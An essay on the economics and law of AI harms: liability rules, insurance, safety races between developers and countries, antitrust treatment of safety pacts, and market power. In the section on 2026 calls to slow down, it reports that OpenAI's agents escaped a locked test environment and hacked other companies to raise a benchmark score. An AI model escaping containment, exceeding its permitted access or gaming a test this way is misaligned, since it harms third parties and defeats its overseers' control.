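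Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that jurors would make theirs after seeing how the system had failed, when they know more than a regulator did before its release. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but if juries must estimate the risk, liability loses one of its main attractions, which was that nobody in government had to.

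A developer might also prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would then have to judge how well precautions against small accidents would work against a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

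Chen and Hua (*The Economic Journal*, 2026) reached a related result by modelling firms whose AI products can harm third parties in ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. An earlier version, *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), gives self-driving vehicles as its example. Firms in the model decide how much autonomy to give the AI and how much to spend on safety research. Making firms pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can improve welfare because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy, even if it also discourages some safety research.

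A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research if the research reduces AI's risks generally. If the research targets only the extreme risk, no liability rule can do so, and regulation that limits that risk may work better. For example, a car manufacturer that pays for ordinary crashes has little to gain from research that would prevent only a simultaneous failure of every car on the road. Higher damages in ordinary cases can therefore help, as Weil hopes, but they do the least to encourage research aimed specifically at preventing a catastrophe.

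### The law in Europe and the United States

European countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law, according to Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability*. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect and show that it caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

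The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but businesses can't claim under it, so a company whose systems an AI agent had wrecked would have to seek compensation some other way. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. *New product liability in the Age of AI* (De Boiscuillé, 2026) concludes that the reform successfully brings AI within product liability but only partly deals with the difficulty of proving a claim.

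The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue for carelessness. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a developer's or deployer's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law continues to govern these claims.

In the United States, ordinary negligence law clearly applies to AI developers, but courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with four related cases, so no higher court will review that ruling.

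Most of these early cases concern harm to users, but one involves an external harm in the strict sense. In December 2025 the estate of a woman whose son killed her sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

California has passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) compares this to the rule for other ultrahazardous activities. A companion bill would treat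 frontier models as products. The institute argues that this would stop developers from using contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that can't test the models properly.

Strict product liability could discourage some safety measures. If courts treated every failure of a safety filter as a defect, a developer might be better off without the filter. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) proposes that a filter count as defective only if it works less safely than consumers would expect after a proper warning.

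### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the effect of liability. If an insurer can see how careful a developer is, the insurer can charge about $400,000 a year to cover the agent with a monitor and $1 million without one. The developer then has the same reason to run the monitor as if it paid the damages itself. If the insurer can't tell whether the monitor is running, full cover would remove that reason, so insurers usually leave customers with part of the risk.

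Weil wants legislators to require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous a model's capabilities are. A developer could release the model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money instead. This would help with over-optimistic developers, because an insurer that disagreed with them would charge more from the start.

Many insurers have been trying to avoid these risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some underwriters at Lloyd's of London, however, cover losses from faulty chatbots.

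One reason for caution is that many of an insurer's customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If they all come from the same flaw in one model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the flaw appears. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but a small insurer could go bankrupt.

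If no insurer will sell the cover, a law that requires it effectively bans every developer that can't raise the money itself. Weil would accept that result for dangerous models. But an insurer may refuse because it lacks data or fears too many claims at once, even when the product's benefits exceed its expected harm. Insurance that is available doesn't solve the problem of catastrophes either. If a disaster causes $1 trillion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $999 billion.

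Several proposals try to fill this gap. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. This would give them a reason to monitor one another, but five firms worth $10 billion each could together cover only 5% of a $1 trillion loss.

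Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would make the government the insurer of last resort and have it charge developers a fee based on their risk. For the firm with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, the full fee would be $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save the firm $500 million a year, so it would now take the $50 million precaution. But the fee is close to a tax set in advance, and someone has to estimate the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers.

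### Whether existing law is enough

Some writers think governments should rely on the laws they already have. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026), John Chisholm of the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, argues that fraud and negligence are unlawful whether or not someone used AI. He gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered it to compensate the passenger.

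Chisholm thinks that judges learn more from real disputes than legislators do from imagined ones, and that fear of blame makes regulators too cautious. These are good reasons to leave ordinary accidents largely to the courts, and the Air Canada case needed no new law about chatbots.

They are less convincing where existing law offers victims no remedy. Negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by a badly designed AI sales agent may have no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should fill this gap by borrowing duties from criminal law and other fields, but they have not yet done so. Judges also learn little from cases that settle.

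Chisholm would accept a new rule if lawmakers could name a specific danger and show why current law doesn't address it adequately. Both conditions hold when a firm would pay for at most 1% of the harm it risks causing. If that harm is a pandemic, courts can learn from it only after people have died.

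## Competition between developers and between countries as a cause of harm

A developer that spends more on safety than courts and regulators require may lose customers to its rivals, because safety work costs money and delays the next model. If every developer holds back for this reason, they may all do less safety work than any of them would like. Equal rules may therefore protect outsiders, even though a demand for them can sound like a complaint about unfair competition.

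### A race that neither developer wants

Suppose two developers together earn $400 million a year before the costs of safety work and accidents. Safety work costs a developer $60 million a year and stops its models from causing accidents. If both do the work, or both skip it, each gets half the market. If only one skips it, that developer releases its models sooner and gets three-quarters.

Accidents mostly hurt outsiders, who can expect to lose $800 million a year if careless developers serve the whole market. Accidents also reduce customers' confidence in AI generally, which costs each developer $100 million a year, regardless of which developer was careless. If a careless developer serves three-quarters of the market, these losses are three-quarters as large.

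| | Developer A | Developer B | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the safety work | +$140 million | +$140 million | $0 |
| Only A does it | −$35 million | +$225 million | −$600 million |
| Neither does it | +$100 million | +$100 million | −$800 million |

B earns more by skipping the work, whatever A does. If A does the work, B earns $225 million by skipping it and $140 million by doing it. If A skips it, B earns $100 million by skipping it too and loses $35 million by doing it. A faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both skip the work, and each earns $40 million less than if both had done it.

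Requiring both developers to do the work adds $40 million to each one's profit and spares outsiders $800 million. If the rule covers only A, customers move to B, so outsiders are spared only $200 million and A may go out of business. A therefore has a good argument for extending the rule to B, unlike the bakery that wanted a noise curfew for a rival with no neighbours.

A corrective charge would also end the race. If B had to pay for the $600 million of harm it causes by being the only careless developer, skipping the work would turn its $140 million profit into a $375 million loss. The race therefore matters most where nobody can collect such a charge, such as when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer.

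The developers could promise each other to do the safety work, but each would gain $85 million in the first year by breaking the promise. If the other responded by stopping its own safety work, the developer that broke the promise would earn $40 million less in each later year. Keeping the promise is more profitable only if the market lasts on these terms for at least three years after the first. That is a long time in AI, and a developer that expects a short lead to become permanent has even less reason to keep the promise.

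Real developers may have better incentives than these. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If careful developers won enough staff and customers this way, skipping safety work would not benefit a developer. But Amodei is judging his own company's influence, and he accepts that commercial pressure towards carelessness is "very real". He also admits that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

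### Safety rules for developers and for deployers

Two firms can leave safety work to each other even when they aren't rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in PNAS in July 2026) examines a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. In Fast Company Middle East, one of the three researchers gives the example of a company that turns a model into an application for clinical notes.

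In the model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's AI model, for the deployer's finished product, or for both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. The deployer adds its own work and sells the product, and the two firms share the revenue. Either firm can withdraw if it expects to lose money.

The numbers below rescale one of their examples. Each point of safety adds $1 million to the product's revenue, which the firms split equally, but each further point costs more than the last. A firm's profit from safety, in millions of dollars, is

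total safety / 2 − (its own safety work)² / 40

Each firm also earns $7.5 million from the product's performance, which these rules do not affect.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Deployer's safety work | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Finished product must reach 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | $15.5 million | $9.1 million |
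| Finished product must reach 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | $19.5 million | $5.1 million |
| Developer must reach 20, finished product 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |

With no rule, each firm stops at 10 points, for a total of 20, because the next point would cost it more than the half-million dollars it would get back. A rule that the finished product must reach 16 makes the product less safe, because the developer then knows that the deployer will have to reach 16 even without help. By doing no safety work, the developer gives up $2 million of revenue but saves $2.5 million. The product's safety falls from 20 points to 16, and the deployer pays for all of it.

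In this example, a rule on the deployer alone reduces safety if set between 15 and 20 points. A stricter rule increases safety, but the deployer has to do all the work, and above 30 points it would give up unless the developer helped.

Rules for both firms can leave both better off. In the last row, each firm does twice as much safety work as it would have chosen and earns $2.5 million more. Neither would do this without a rule, because it would pay the whole cost of each extra point and receive only half the revenue. If they promised each other to do more, the developer wouldn't rely on the deployer's promise, because the deployer moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised.

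A minimum requirement on the developer must be high enough to deter free-riding. If the finished product must reach 16 points and the developer must contribute at least 2, it contributes exactly 2. If it must contribute at least 5, it no longer gains by free-riding and goes back to contributing 10, twice what the rule requires.

Laufer and colleagues show that in a broad class of such games, at least one weak rule on deployers backfires if both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The problem remains even if the firms can renegotiate how they share the revenue. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

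The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid half as much for each point, the firms would reach only 10 points without a rule, and a rule on the deployer would backfire only if it were set between 7.5 and 10. If customers paid nothing for safety, the firms would do no safety work, so no rule could reduce it. Customers have a reason to pay for a product that won't harm them, but much less reason to pay for one that won't harm strangers. A rule is therefore more likely to backfire when it targets harm to users than when it targets external harm.

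The model also leaves out things that matter in practice. It excludes outsiders, so "better off" refers only to the two firms. Its main results concern one developer and one deployer, with no competing developers. It measures safety with a single number and assumes the regulator can enforce its standard. Adapting an AI model sometimes weakens its safeguards, but the deployer in the study can only add to the developer's work. The study is a good reason not to place every duty on deployers, but it doesn't show whether any existing law has made AI less safe.

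### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were worried about the race between them. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

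A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, and Willison (2026) gave a figure of 1,324 a few days later. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI supported the statement and wanted to contribute to government-led work.

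In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI development to slow down now. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's escaped agents could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

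The first government response was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which six AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It created no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might expose a developer that skipped its safety work, but the accord by itself does not take away the $85 million the developer would gain.

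Amodei's November essay therefore asks for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would do:

- require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block a release or a training run
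- give evaluators inside each company roughly the access of an employee
- stop a much more capable model from helping to build its successors during a waiting period
- limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which also reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. The difference is poor evidence of the company's motives either way. A critic could call it hypocritical to ask for a delay several times longer than the one it already accepts, but a sincere developer in the two-developer race would do the same, because a long wait puts it at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too.

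Amodei's main argument for binding everyone is that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in early December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but whether Congress will act is uncertain. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

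### Safety agreements and cartels

Until a law exists, the developers could agree among themselves to slow down. But cartels also agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. In the two-developer race, each company earns $40 million more if both do the safety work, and they could also earn more by both raising their prices. Officials therefore can't tell from a pact's profitability whether it is a safety agreement or a cartel. They have to find out whether it reduces harm to outsiders and whether it is more restrictive than it needs to be.

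Companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable to a plastics company. Rivals can also agree to be less careful, which ends the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better.

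American courts tend to reject the argument that competition is dangerous. A professional society of engineers once barred its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Antitrust law mainly protects customers and the competitive process, but the people who benefit most from a safety agreement may be neither customers nor competitors. A court may therefore have no proper way to count the $800 million of harm that outsiders avoid.

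Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, seeking to represent paid users across the country. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI progress. They say the agreement was made largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the essay and the statements of support came within nine hours. The subscribers argue that slower progress would reduce the value of what they pay for.

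The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Similar statements by the companies' leaders aren't enough, because rivals can lawfully reach the same decision separately. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law also treats lobbying differently from private agreements. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally allowed rivals to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

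In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Officials were suspicious, including Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, who doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The companies were later seeking an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao,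 2026) called the request "a ruse".

Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the authorities would help. The Justice Department can provide this through a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if officials began weighing lost competition against safety, they would soon have to weigh it against other social goals. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts it quotes, but not all of them sided with the companies. One said that developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives and wanted the government to regulate them in advance.

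Much safety work may need no antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller thinks developers already have several lawful ways to cooperate. Sharing information about a newly discovered security flaw, for example, helps every company protect outsiders without limiting what any of them sells. An agreement on how fast to improve models is much closer to a restriction on output.

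If such a limit is necessary, setting it by law would be better than granting an exemption that lets the companies set it. A law can bind a developer that refuses to join, and officials have to defend it in public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is harmful but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. The subscribers' lawyer also attacked "private self-serving agreements" on safety. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection, because the government would enforce the limits.

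### When the harm crosses a border

Governments can end up in the same position as the two developers. Suppose two equal countries each have an AI industry. A safety rule costs a country's firms $1 billion a year and prevents $4 billion of harm. Half of that harm would occur in the other country, because cyberattacks and pandemics spread. If only one country adopts the rule, $2 billion of business moves to the other.

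| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the rule | +$3 billion | +$3 billion |
| Only A adopts it | −$1 billion | +$4 billion |
| Neither adopts it | $0 | $0 |

Each country does better without the rule, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it. Yet both would be $3 billion better off if both adopted it.

If country A is careful, it loses out for two reasons. Half of the harm it prevents would have fallen on foreigners, so half of the benefit is external. A also loses $2 billion of business to country B. That loss is only pecuniary, but A's government answers to its own citizens, and B's gain does not compensate them.

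How easily a firm can escape a rule depends on what the rule covers. If a government regulates the AI services sold to its residents, as the EU's AI Act does, a developer that moves abroad must still comply or give up those customers. But if it regulates how companies train models, a developer can train them somewhere else. In its London case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its complaint about training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in Britain. That doesn't prove that Stability chose the location to avoid British law, but it shows that a national rule on training can fail to reach models trained abroad.

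Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold examine this competition between governments in *AI Regulation* (2025), drawing on the history of privacy, copyright, competition law and cloud computing. If countries have different rules, companies can move work to the most lenient country, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. If countries try to stop this by closing their markets, companies face separate requirements in each. Lancieri and colleagues expect groups of countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, but think conflicting interests will make wider agreement difficult.

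Some differences between countries' AI rules are desirable. A country where few people have access to a doctor may reasonably accept a medical chatbot that another country would reject, if the risk falls on its own patients. A country has a weaker claim to decide alone whether a developer may publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

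### Border charges and access to markets

Climate policy offers one answer to the loss of business. The EU's carbon border charge applies to steel, cement and several other goods imported since January 2026. Importers owe money for the emissions from making these goods, though the EU is still phasing the charge in. Suppose making a ton of imported steel emits two tons of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 a ton. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160. If the steelmaker has already paid a carbon price of €30 a ton at home, the importer owes €100, so the foreign government has a reason to tax carbon itself and keep the money.

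An importing country can use a charge on the emissions from making steel to shelter its own steelmakers. It does so if it charges foreign steel more than domestic steel for the same emissions. If the rate is the same, the charge gives rivals equal rules and reduces an external harm.

A government could bar companies from selling a foreign AI model until it passes the same safety tests as domestic models. Suppose country A does this, which keeps businesses from leaving. A gains $1 billion even if it adopts the rule alone, because it prevents $2 billion of harm at home at a cost of $1 billion. Country B is then $3 billion better off if it adopts the rule too, but only $2 billion better off if it refuses, so both countries adopt it.

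This works because the rule is worth its cost even to a country that counts only its own gains. If the rule cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion, A would lose $1 billion by acting alone, even if it lost no business, although both countries would still gain $1 billion each by acting together. Keeping business at home removes only one of the two reasons for doing too little. The other is that part of the benefit goes to other countries, and dealing with that takes an agreement or some pressure on countries that stay out. In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, even a small tariff could lead many countries to join and cut their emissions.

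AI would be harder to control at the border than steel. Inspectors can estimate how much carbon dioxide a steelworks emits per ton of steel, but nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a model will help a terrorist. Rules on market access would also miss models that a company uses only internally, and Amodei thinks internal use needs rules because it lets AI speed up the building of its successors. Once a foreign developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them, so there is no importer to charge.

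### Whether restraint helps less careful rivals

Opponents of strict rules often argue that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He rejects a complete pause partly because, he writes, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Suppose a careful country leads a careless one. If the careful country races ahead, it has an 80% chance of keeping its lead, but its haste creates a 4% chance of a catastrophe. If the careless country takes the lead, the chance is 10%. The overall risk from racing is

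80% × 4% + 20% × 10% = 5.2%

Suppose that slowing down would cut the careful country's own risk to 2%. The overall risk would fall to 4.4% if the country had a 70% chance of keeping its lead, but would rise to 6% if that chance were only 50%. In this example, slowing down is safer if the chance of keeping the lead is above 60%.

So the objection can be right only if slowing down would lose much of the lead and the rival is more dangerous. It also matters whether developers use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

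In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues more broadly against racing. He says a country that gives up safety rules to stay ahead won't stay ahead for long, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He notes that the performance gap between the leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Weak rules, in his view, would also leave every country more exposed to propaganda, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control.

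The narrowing gap supports Abiri's argument less clearly than he suggests. If a lead disappears within months whatever a country does, sacrificing safety to protect it makes little sense. But a small lead is easier to lose by slowing down, and a few months could matter if AI starts to improve itself much faster. Abiri also argues that good regulation helps innovation, crediting environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. Both companies also received generous government support, so they are weak evidence that rules alone would strengthen a country's AI industry.

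The fear of falling behind combines the worry that foreign companies will win customers and profits with the worry that a hostile state will use advanced AI for cyberattacks or build it carelessly. A government that relaxes a safety rule because of the first worry is protecting its own firms from competition at the expense of outsiders, which the principle rejects. The second worry is about an external harm, which a government can reasonably weigh against the harm its own developers might do. Politicians who warn about losing the race do not always make clear which worry they mean.

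A government worried about a rival country can try to slow that country's developers as well as its own. Amodei would combine domestic regulation with strict controls on chip exports to China, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against the theft of model weights. These measures could give American developers more time for safety work. But they could also convince China that the United States wants to win rather than reduce the danger, which would give China less reason to restrain its own developers.

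Slowing down could be safer than racing if both countries did it. Suppose an agreement led the careless country to take enough precautions to reduce its risk from 10% to 6%. Even if the careful country then had only a 50% chance of keeping its lead, the overall risk would be 4%, lower than from racing. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline doesn't limit either country, and an agreement that did would need a way to detect cheating. Anthropic can invite evaluators to work in its offices, but the United States and China would be far more reluctant to let each other's inspectors into their most advanced laboratories.

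## Market power in AI, which externality rules do not correct

Rivalry between developers can make AI more dangerous, but a lack of rivalry also causes harm. When a company has market power, some customers pay too much and others go without, and the company may shut out rivals who would have served them better. These losses fall on buyers and excluded sellers rather than on outsiders, so a charge for pollution or accidents does not reduce them and can make them worse.

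### A pollution tax on a monopolist

In the brick market, competition produced 80 loads when 60 would have been best, and a tax of $20 a load corrected this. If one company owns every kiln, it has to lower its price on all its other loads to sell one more, so that load adds only 100 − 2Q to its revenue. The company stops at 40 loads, where this equals its own cost of $20, and charges $60.

There is now less smoke than at the best output, but also too few bricks. Buyers would value each load between the 40th and the 60th at more than the $40 it costs society. Society loses $200 because nobody makes those loads. The $20 tax cuts output further, to 30 loads, and raises the loss to $450. The economist James Buchanan made this argument in 1969 and concluded that a tax equal to the external cost is safe to recommend only under competition.

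Many markets have a handful of sellers. The table assumes that each brickmaker chooses its output by taking the others' output as given.

| Brickmakers | Loads without tax | Loss compared with the best output | Loads with $20 tax | Loss compared with the best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $200 | 30 | $450 |
| 3 | 60 | $0 | 45 | $112.50 |
| 9 | 72 | $72 | 54 | $18 |
| Very many | 80 | $200 | 60 | $0 |

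With three sellers, the shortage of bricks exactly offsets the smoke, so the best tax is zero. The $20 tax does more good than harm only if there are more than six sellers. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, similarly found that a tax can still help under monopoly if the monopoly distorts the market only slightly.

A government could get the monopolist to produce 60 loads with a single policy, but it would have to subsidize the company by $40 a load even though its production makes smoke. Restoring competition and then charging the $20 tax is more sensible, because each policy deals with one problem.

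Buchanan's argument is weaker if a company can cut its smoke without cutting its output. Suppose a filter costing $5 a load removes all the smoke. The tax would lead the monopolist to fit the filter, and the net value of the market would rise from $1,600 to about $2,110, even though the monopolist would make slightly fewer bricks. This is a reason to tax a data centre's emissions, which it can reduce by buying cleaner power, rather than its computation. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so computing is already expensive relative to what it costs to provide.

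### Chips, cloud computing, models and distribution

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but they depend on a few large companies in the layers below. Those companies also need a way to reach users, such as a search engine or a phone's default assistant.

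| Bottleneck | Largest shares | What authorities have done |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia: over 80% of AI accelerators. TSMC: about 70% of contract chipmaking | China reached a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | The EU opened inquiries into Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025 |
| Models sold to businesses | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | Britain ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025 without a full investigation |
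| Distribution through search | Google: about 90% of searches | An American judge found an illegal monopoly in 2024 and banned exclusive deals in 2025 |

These are estimates for 2025. The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, and the model figures come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

A large market share doesn't prove market power, because customers may be able to leave easily. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had half of the business market for models in 2023, but its lead did not last long. Market positions in chips and cloud computing have changed much less. A company that wants to replace Nvidia's chips may have to rewrite software, and a rival chip designer may still need TSMC to make its product.

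Partnerships can give a cloud company influence over a developer without a merger. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, warned that Microsoft, Google and Amazon could use their investments to see a young rival's research early and steer the rival away from threatening them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, without a formal acquisition that would have required approval. The danger was real, but this partnership has since loosened. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and days later OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon.

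Distribution offers a clearer case of possible exclusion. In October 2025 Meta said it would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, while its own chatbot stayed in the app. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December. If WhatsApp's users are hard to reach any other way, Meta controls access that its competitors need, like the baker who owned the only flour mill.

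### Software that learns to keep prices high

AI can also create market power in other industries. Sellers who use software to set their prices may end up charging as much as a cartel would, without having agreed to do so.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices and remember both sellers' last prices. The programs used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation, and updates it after each sale period:

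new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to the prices with the best estimates. They could not communicate and started with no information about the market. On average, they earned 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made over competition. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

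Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to high prices over the following periods. The forced cut usually reduced the first program's long-run profit.

A simple example shows why such retaliation works. Two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price and $60 at a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $150 that day, after which both charge the low price for good. If δ is the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, keeping the high price pays when

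δ ≥ (150 − 100) / (150 − 60) = 5/9

If the shops change prices every few minutes, the next period is so close that δ is almost 1, and a shop that undercuts its rival gains very little before the rival responds.

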